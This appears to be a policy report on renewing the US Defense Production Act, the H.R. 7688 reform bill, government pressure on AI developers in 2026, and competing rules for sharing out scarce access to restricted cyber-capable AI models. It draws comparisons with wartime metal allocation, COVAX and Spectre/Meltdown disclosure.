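By then, the powers that officials had reportedly discussed were due to expire in less than three weeks. Most of the Act had been due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August as part of a stopgap funding bill, changed that date to 11 December.

The House took up the Senate's version on 1 September, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the bill on 2 September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) dates the signing to 3 September and confirms that the law extended the defence production powers. Both dates are well before the deadline, so the Act did not lapse.

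The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

Four sections of the Act have no expiry date: section 104, which bars the use of the Act for wage or price controls unless Congress has authorised them; section 707, on liability; section 708, on voluntary agreements; and section 721, the basis for government reviews of foreign investment in American companies. None of these lets the President make a company accept or prioritise an order. If Congress let the rest of the Act lapse on 11 December, he could not issue new rated orders or allocations under it, though he could still demand information for a time.

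### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, less than seven weeks after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. The bill would renew the expiring powers until 30 September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

Its most important change to Title I limits when the President can use the priority and allocation powers. He could use them only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the Health Secretary. At present he can use them whenever he considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence.

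The emergency requirement would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out in February. Trump would have had to declare a national emergency or point to an existing one, and Anthropic could have argued that removing its usage policy would do nothing to address that emergency. But the President decides when to declare an emergency, so the requirement would slow a determined administration without stopping it. The emergency over malicious cyber activity that Biden cited in 2023 would be an obvious basis for demanding a restricted model to protect power companies, but a poor one for pressing Nvidia to rehire Huang.

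The limit could cause more trouble for ordinary purchases. Most of the Pentagon's routine rated contracts are unrelated to a declared emergency, so the bill, read literally, could remove the basis for their ratings. A President might respond by keeping a broad emergency permanently in force, which would leave the limit with almost no effect.

Another provision could strengthen the government's position by letting the President "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. The bill doesn't define "relevant". A developer's grounds for refusing a rated order, including the one about regularly established terms of sale, are in Commerce's regulations. If AI models count as a critical technology, a government lawyer could argue that the President may waive those grounds. A developer could answer that the provision appears among measures on critical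 minerals and is aimed at contracting and permit rules. The committee could resolve the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

The bill would also centralise decisions by having the director of the White House budget office coordinate departments' use of priority orders. Departments would have to develop a single system for these orders. Under the bill, Hegseth would have needed the budget office's cooperation as well as Commerce's. That might have slowed him down if the White House had doubts, but Trump publicly supported him on the day of the deadline.

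#### Government shareholdings

In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. MP Materials said the purchase relied on section 303 of the Act, although that section doesn't explicitly mention shares. H.R. 7688 would forbid purchases that gave the government 15% or more of a company. It would let the government buy shares only if the company couldn't raise the money privately on commercially reasonable terms, and would require the government to sell them as soon as commercially feasible.

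None of the threats reported in 2026 involved buying shares. But ownership is the most direct way the Act could give officials influence over a chief executive, because shareholders elect the board. The 15% limit would hardly matter for a leading AI company. Bloomberg Law put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February, so the entire $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for the Act in fiscal 2027 would have bought only 8% of the company. The condition about private money would matter much more, since neither Anthropic nor Nvidia has had trouble finding investors.

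The bill also bars loans, subsidies and similar help for companies in which the President, the Vice President, members of the committee overseeing the Act or their close relatives hold 20% or more of a class of shares. The ban addresses one form of favouritism, but it doesn't cover priority orders or government influence over who gets a restricted model.

#### Reports and a technology subcommittee

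Every agency with powers under Title I or Title III would have to report each year on its plans and past actions. A public or internal "dashboard" would list all actions under the Act, and officials would have to testify to Congress.

These rules would make an order easier to scrutinise. They would have revealed little about the threats of 2026, because an agency has no action to list when an official raises the Act in a meeting and then drops it. To cover such threats, Congress would have to require officials to report the formal warnings they give companies as well as the orders.

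The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. It would also bar the President from using the Act's power to demand information to collect sensitive personal information. Neither change would resolve the dispute over Biden's 2023 order.

A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI, semiconductors and other fields affect national defence, and how agencies and industry could use them. It could help officials better understand what a developer can supply, but it would have no power to approve or block an order. Nothing in the Congressional Research Service's account of the bill settles whether access to a model is a material or a service, or whether the government can order a developer to drop its usage policy.

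### The year-end bills and the next Congress

H.R. 7688 will die when the current Congress ends in January unless Congress passes it first, most likely as part of a larger bill. One candidate is the annual defence authorisation bill. The House passed its version in July, and negotiators have been merging it with the Senate committee's. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expects the final version to carry technology and supply-chain measures that can't pass on their own. It lists total spending and the war with Iran among the main unresolved issues, but not the Defense Production Act.

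On 3 December John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, began moving a shell bill that could combine the defence bill with another stopgap (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). There was no published text that day. The White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March, while the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred February (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). If Congress again gives the Act the same end date as the stopgap, the next renewal will fall to the Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January.

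Elizabeth Warren will then chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Act. She criticised the threat against Anthropic in February and called Huang's reinstatement "reckless". Huang is due to testify before the committee in December. Democrats have also promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts and investments. Trump could veto a narrower Act, but he needs a new law to keep the powers past the expiry date, which gives Congress some bargaining power.

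### A broad Act or a narrower one?

Supporters of a broad Act can argue that Congress can't predict what the country will run short of. In 1950, few members were thinking about ventilators, and none about computing capacity for finding software flaws. A rule tied to declared emergencies also works poorly for prevention, since the best time to patch a power grid is before an attack. During the pandemic, some members of Congress complained that Trump was using the Act too slowly.

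Opponents of broad powers object that the Act distorts markets and that officials can use it for purposes Congress never considered. Both parties have made the second objection while out of the White House, Republicans about clean energy and AI reporting and Democrats about Anthropic. Harrell sees a wider pattern in which the administration prefers "getting five companies in a room" to writing regulations. Broad powers may also discourage companies from working with the government, because a developer that has never supplied a product has better grounds to refuse an order for it.

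Much of this disagreement is about when the President may use the Act and for which goods, while the 2026 disputes were mostly about what he may demand. Congress could continue to let the President use the Act in a broad range of circumstances and for many goods, and still limit priority orders to products the company already supplies, on its usual terms, unless Congress has authorised more. An agency could then use such an order to get Claude sooner, but not to remove the usage policy or have the model retrained. Congress would need to limit the allocation power in the same way, or officials could use that instead.

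This would not have helped Nvidia much, because the reported idea was to order chips in quantities that would disrupt its business. The rule against ordering more than an agency needs would have helped more. That rule is now only a Commerce Department regulation, which the department can rewrite, but Congress could make it part of the Act.

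## Ways to share out scarce access among firms, allies and regions

A new Defense Production Act would settle what officials may order, but someone would still have to decide who gets a restricted model first. In 2026 developers and officials mostly decided case by case. Researchers have since proposed more systematic rules, and governments have some experience sharing out metal, vaccines and secret warnings.

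### Computing capacity and risk

Every user of a restricted model takes up computing capacity and adds some risk of a leak or misuse. The White House cited both problems in April when it opposed adding users to Mythos Preview. A rule for sharing out access may solve only one of them.

Computing time frees up when a user stops, and a developer can buy more of it, but a leak may be impossible to undo. *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that expanding Mythos was part of Anthropic's case to investors in the spring.

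Suppose a software maker with excellent security wants 20 units of capacity, and a hospital whose contractors share passwords wants one. If the developer is short of computing capacity, it should admit the hospital and cap the software maker's use, because a security check doesn't free any machines. If the problem is leaks, it should admit the software maker and make the hospital wait, because a cap or a higher price wouldn't make the hospital more secure.

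The case for denying users access also weakens with time, because a refusal protects nobody once an equally capable model is free to download. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones.

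### Seven rules

| Rule | What the decision-maker has to know | Who answers for a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | What the model can do, and how well each customer protects its accounts | The developer, to its owners and customers |
| Government list | Who is under threat, and which systems others depend on | Officials, to Congress and perhaps a court |
| Compulsory allocation | Total capacity, every user's needs and the effect of each cut | The President and the department that issues the order |
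| Licensing by country | Each user's nationality, owner and location | The licensing agency, to its own government |
| Price | Only what each user will pay | Nobody in particular |
| Need | How many people depend on a system, and how exposed it is | Whoever scores the applicants |
| Verified identity with graded functions | Who each user is, and which functions are dangerous | Whoever checks identities and sets the grades |

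In the spring, developers made most of the decisions about who got access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A developer knows its model best and can see how customers use it. But it earns money from the customers it admits, so it has a reason to favour large ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also point out that it can't see classified intelligence about who is under attack.

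They want the White House to develop a federal access strategy and negotiate agreements with developers for agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. Their best example is software that the government owns and maintains itself. No commercial vendor will scan that code, so it stays unexamined unless officials arrange access. But officials who control a government access list could put their own agencies first or use places on it to reward and punish.

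Both of these proposals rely on agreement. The government could issue an allocation order under the Defense Production Act without agreement, but it would need far more information. Bell reports in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* that officials struggled to track stocks of medical supplies during the pandemic. Estimating how many hours of a model a power company needs is much harder than counting masks, and a company that expects a cut has good reason to exaggerate.

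Country rules are simpler to write. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that Anthropic had barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, since September 2025. OpenAI has proposed extending its own programme to democratic allies over time. But an organisation's country is a poor guide to its security. A US-only rule, for example, would exclude a careful Danish grid operator while admitting a careless American firm. Allies can face restrictions too. In late June, several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

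R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues for "open and market-based access" because access tiers favour large firms with lobbyists. It says that a bank with the same model as its attacker has the advantage, since the bank can scan its own source code. It also cites a test by the security start-up Aisle, in which all eight open models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. That test is weaker than it sounds, because Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search a whole operating system for the flaw. The restricted Mythos Preview also outperformed the public GPT-5.5 on a US government test of writing exploits, scoring 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7.

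Price is still a good way to divide computing time among users who are safe to admit, since those who value it least drop out. It doesn't keep out dangerous users, because criminals can pay too. It also undervalues public services, because a hospital will bid based on its own losses from an outage, which may be much smaller than the harm to patients. R Street worries that small organisations lose out when someone else picks the users, but they would also be outbid in an auction. Subsidised credits for hospitals and utilities would help, though someone would then have to decide who deserves them.

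Ee and Kraprayoon would start with need, which they measure by reach and consequence. Reach favours cloud companies and security firms that protect many customers at once. Consequence favours power, water, transport and communications, especially systems that would take days to restore. The neediest organisations are often the least able to use the model or guard their accounts, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for finished tools and for engineers to install them. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

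OpenAI prefers to check identities and unlock more functions for users who prove more about themselves. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated checks on individuals, according to OpenAI. In April it added tiers, the highest giving access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), an OpenAI researcher said, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI still decides who reaches the top tier, but applicants know what they have to prove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the idea to all AI, with anonymous use of weak models, registration for stronger ones and vetting of organisations for the strongest.

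Graded access reduces risk without excluding anyone completely, but it depends on being able to separate a model's functions. Filters do this imperfectly. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a training method that isolates abilities such as cybersecurity and virology within the model, so that a developer can serve different variants to different users. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on frontier models. Identity checks do not stop a verified employee from misusing an account or having it stolen.

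Any of these rules also needs terms for what happens after admission, including when access ends, because a place without an end date is hard to pass on to the next applicant. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that give academics access to AI, found that they usually stated who could get in but often omitted or were unclear about who was accountable and how long access lasted.

### Ten places and twenty applicants

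Suppose a developer can serve 10 users and has 20 applicants: 4 American agencies, 5 large software makers, 4 hospitals, 4 small utilities and 3 allied governments. The software makers would scan their five products, which all 20 applicants run. The other 15 would scan their own code and settings, which nobody else has examined.

- Under a price rule, the software makers bid most, followed by the agencies and one of the allies.
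- With a government list, officials admit all the agencies, then the utilities because they fear an attack on power and water, and give the last 2 places to software makers.
- Under a need rule based on consequence, the hospitals and utilities come first, followed by the 2 most exposed agencies.

Suppose also that each hospital or small utility has a 5% chance of leaking access during the year, and everyone else has a 1% chance.

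| Rule | Own systems left unscanned (of 15) | Shared products left unscanned (of 5) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10: all hospitals and utilities, 2 allies | 0 | 10% |
| Government list | 7: all hospitals and allies | 3 | 23% |
| Need | 5: 2 agencies, all allies | 5 | 35% |

The need rule protects the most organisations directly, but all 20 still run five products that nobody has scanned. A hospital might fix its own settings and still be breached through a flaw in its operating system. If the scorer had measured need by reach instead, the software makers would have ranked first, and the result would have been closer to the price rule's.

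A different use of the places works better than any of the three. The developer admits the 5 software makers, the 3 allies and 2 agencies, and one of those agencies scans systems for the hospitals, the utilities and the agencies left out. Every product and every system then gets a scan, and the chance of a leak stays at 10%. But if each scan takes a week, the last of the ten organisations left out waits ten weeks. They also have to trust the agency with a list of their weaknesses, which would be easier if it had no interest in attacking networks.

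Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that CISA and the NSA first try automated attack tests on federal networks. CISA could later offer the tests to infrastructure operators and local governments.

### Copper, steel and aluminium

The Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War is the classic American system for dividing a scarce supply. Every quarter, officials allotted copper, steel and aluminium to 14 "claimant agencies", according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). These included the armed forces and offices representing civilian supply, housing and aid to allies. In 2026, a small hospital applying for access to a restricted model had no such office to represent it.

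When the Korean War began, the Truman administration tried looser controls first. Dorn (2024) recounts in *Red gold* that these quickly proved inadequate, and planners went back to the stricter system. Time reported that the new plan would replace a "tangle of stopgap priorities" from 1 July 1951, but that civilian producers would have to compete for whatever metal the defence programme left over. Makers of cars, stoves and televisions had already had their steel cut by 20% in April, and a 30% cut was due in July.

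Dorn credits the mobilisation with "remarkable successes" but concludes that it missed many of its goals, partly because copper was short worldwide. American planners also failed to get a strong international system for sharing copper, which made shortages at home worse. The warning for AI models is that priority orders work well only when few buyers have them. If every agency and hospital gets a rating, the ratings no longer establish who goes first, and someone has to divide the supply.

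The comparison with copper applies to computing capacity but not to risk. A careless factory could waste only its own share of copper, while a careless firm with a copy of a model could leak the whole model. Quarterly allocation would also be slow for models whose cyber abilities double in under five months.

### Vaccines

COVAX, an international programme led by the World Health Organization and partner bodies, tried to share out COVID-19 vaccines among countries by population. Each participating country was to get enough for up to 20% of its people before the remaining doses were shared out by need. Richer countries made their own contracts with manufacturers and took most of the early supply. In spring 2021 India, home to COVAX's main early supplier, held back exports during its own outbreak. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year but delivered less than half.

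The programme had a clear and defensible rule but didn't control the supply. An international scheme for restricted models would have the same weakness, since an American export order could stop deliveries overnight, as one did in June 2026.

Ee and Kraprayoon draw another lesson from the pandemic. China's lockdowns bought time, but its vaccines were less potent and too few elderly people took them, so a deadly wave followed when the restrictions ended. Keeping a model from attackers for six months similarly does little good if hospitals spend those months waiting for access.

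However, population would be a poor measure of a country's need for a model, because a small country may run ports or cables that many others depend on. Unlike a vaccine dose, a restricted model can also be used as a weapon. A dose mainly protects the person who receives it, but the patches a model leads to cost almost nothing to copy, so countries don't have to compete for them as they did for doses.

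### Early warning of Spectre and Meltdown

The closest precedent in cybersecurity is deciding who learns about a security flaw before the public does. In June 2017 Google's researchers told Intel about flaws in its processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. With Meltdown, a customer renting part of a cloud server could spy on others using the same machine. Intel and other companies told a small group and worked on fixes until the flaws became public in January 2018.

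The companies' choice of whom to tell drew complaints from those left out. Joyent, a smaller American cloud company, learned of the flaws when the public did. "Other folks had a six-month head start", its technology chief said in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Intel didn't tell US-CERT, the American government's cyber-emergency team, until 3 January. It said it saw no need because hackers hadn't exploited the flaws, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Some Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Huawei, knew earlier. Federal Times' *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (2018) reported that members of Congress thought the Chinese government had therefore probably known before the American government. HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms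 To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government* cites security experts who saw no evidence of misuse.

Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle vulnerability disclosures, called the response to Meltdown and Spectre "reasonably successful" but said it should have included more vendors and the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*. He told Defense One (2018) that it was hard to avoid notifying foreigners because the internet crosses borders. A rule excluding companies by country would have kept out some of those that had to test or install the fixes.

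So the list the companies chose protected many users but missed small competitors and the companies' own government. Anthropic's first list for Mythos Preview also favoured large firms, although Anthropic did brief officials. The analogy fails for leaks, because leaking the 2017 warning would have exposed a few known flaws that already had a deadline for fixing, while leaking access to a model gives away the means to find many more. Early notice also takes no computing capacity, so a company can extend it to smaller firms much more cheaply than it can extend model access.

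### Can a few users patch for everyone?

If patches are easy to copy, most organisations may not need the model. A few users could scan the software that everyone runs and send out the fixes, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing and the Treasury's clearinghouse. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise calls for a joint effort across industries to patch the most important flaws that frontier models find.

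Mosk provides the best evidence so far on the first half of this plan. He compared 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

Organisations outside the programme may have gained too. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Use of the model apparently led skilled people to switch to software it hadn't been used on.

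The effect on attacks is less clear. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited didn't change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws whether a firm discloses 1,000 or 2,800, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.5%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. It is still reassuring that attackers didn't exploit more flaws when more were disclosed. Other differences between the groups could also explain part of the result, because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

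Mosk couldn't observe whether customers installed the patches, which is the weakest step in shared patching. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's figures on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. Security teams handled each flaw they reached about as quickly as before, but their workload grew by 78%. These figures predate Mythos Preview, which added to that workload.

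Operators often have good reasons to delay patching. A hospital needs its systems running all day, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, an update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want AI tools that suggest other protections when an operator can't patch. Vendors also delay. Sistany argues that they start with the flaws that are cheapest to fix and tend to leave those built into a product's design, which are often among the most valuable to an attacker.

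Government funding has not shifted toward installing fixes for software flaws. Executive Order 14409 directed the White House budget office to look for grants for developing AI that detects flaws, although detection has already become inexpensive. The administration also proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), although CISA is the agency best placed to help small operators install the fixes.

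An organisation that runs mostly standard software would probably benefit more from quick patches and someone to install them than from access to a restricted model. This is true in any country, since a hospital in Munich can install the same Windows update as one in Ohio. Exceptions include a water company whose control system came from a local contractor and a ministry that wrote its own tax software, because no outside vendor is scanning that code. Such organisations need to use the model themselves or have a tester they trust use it for them.
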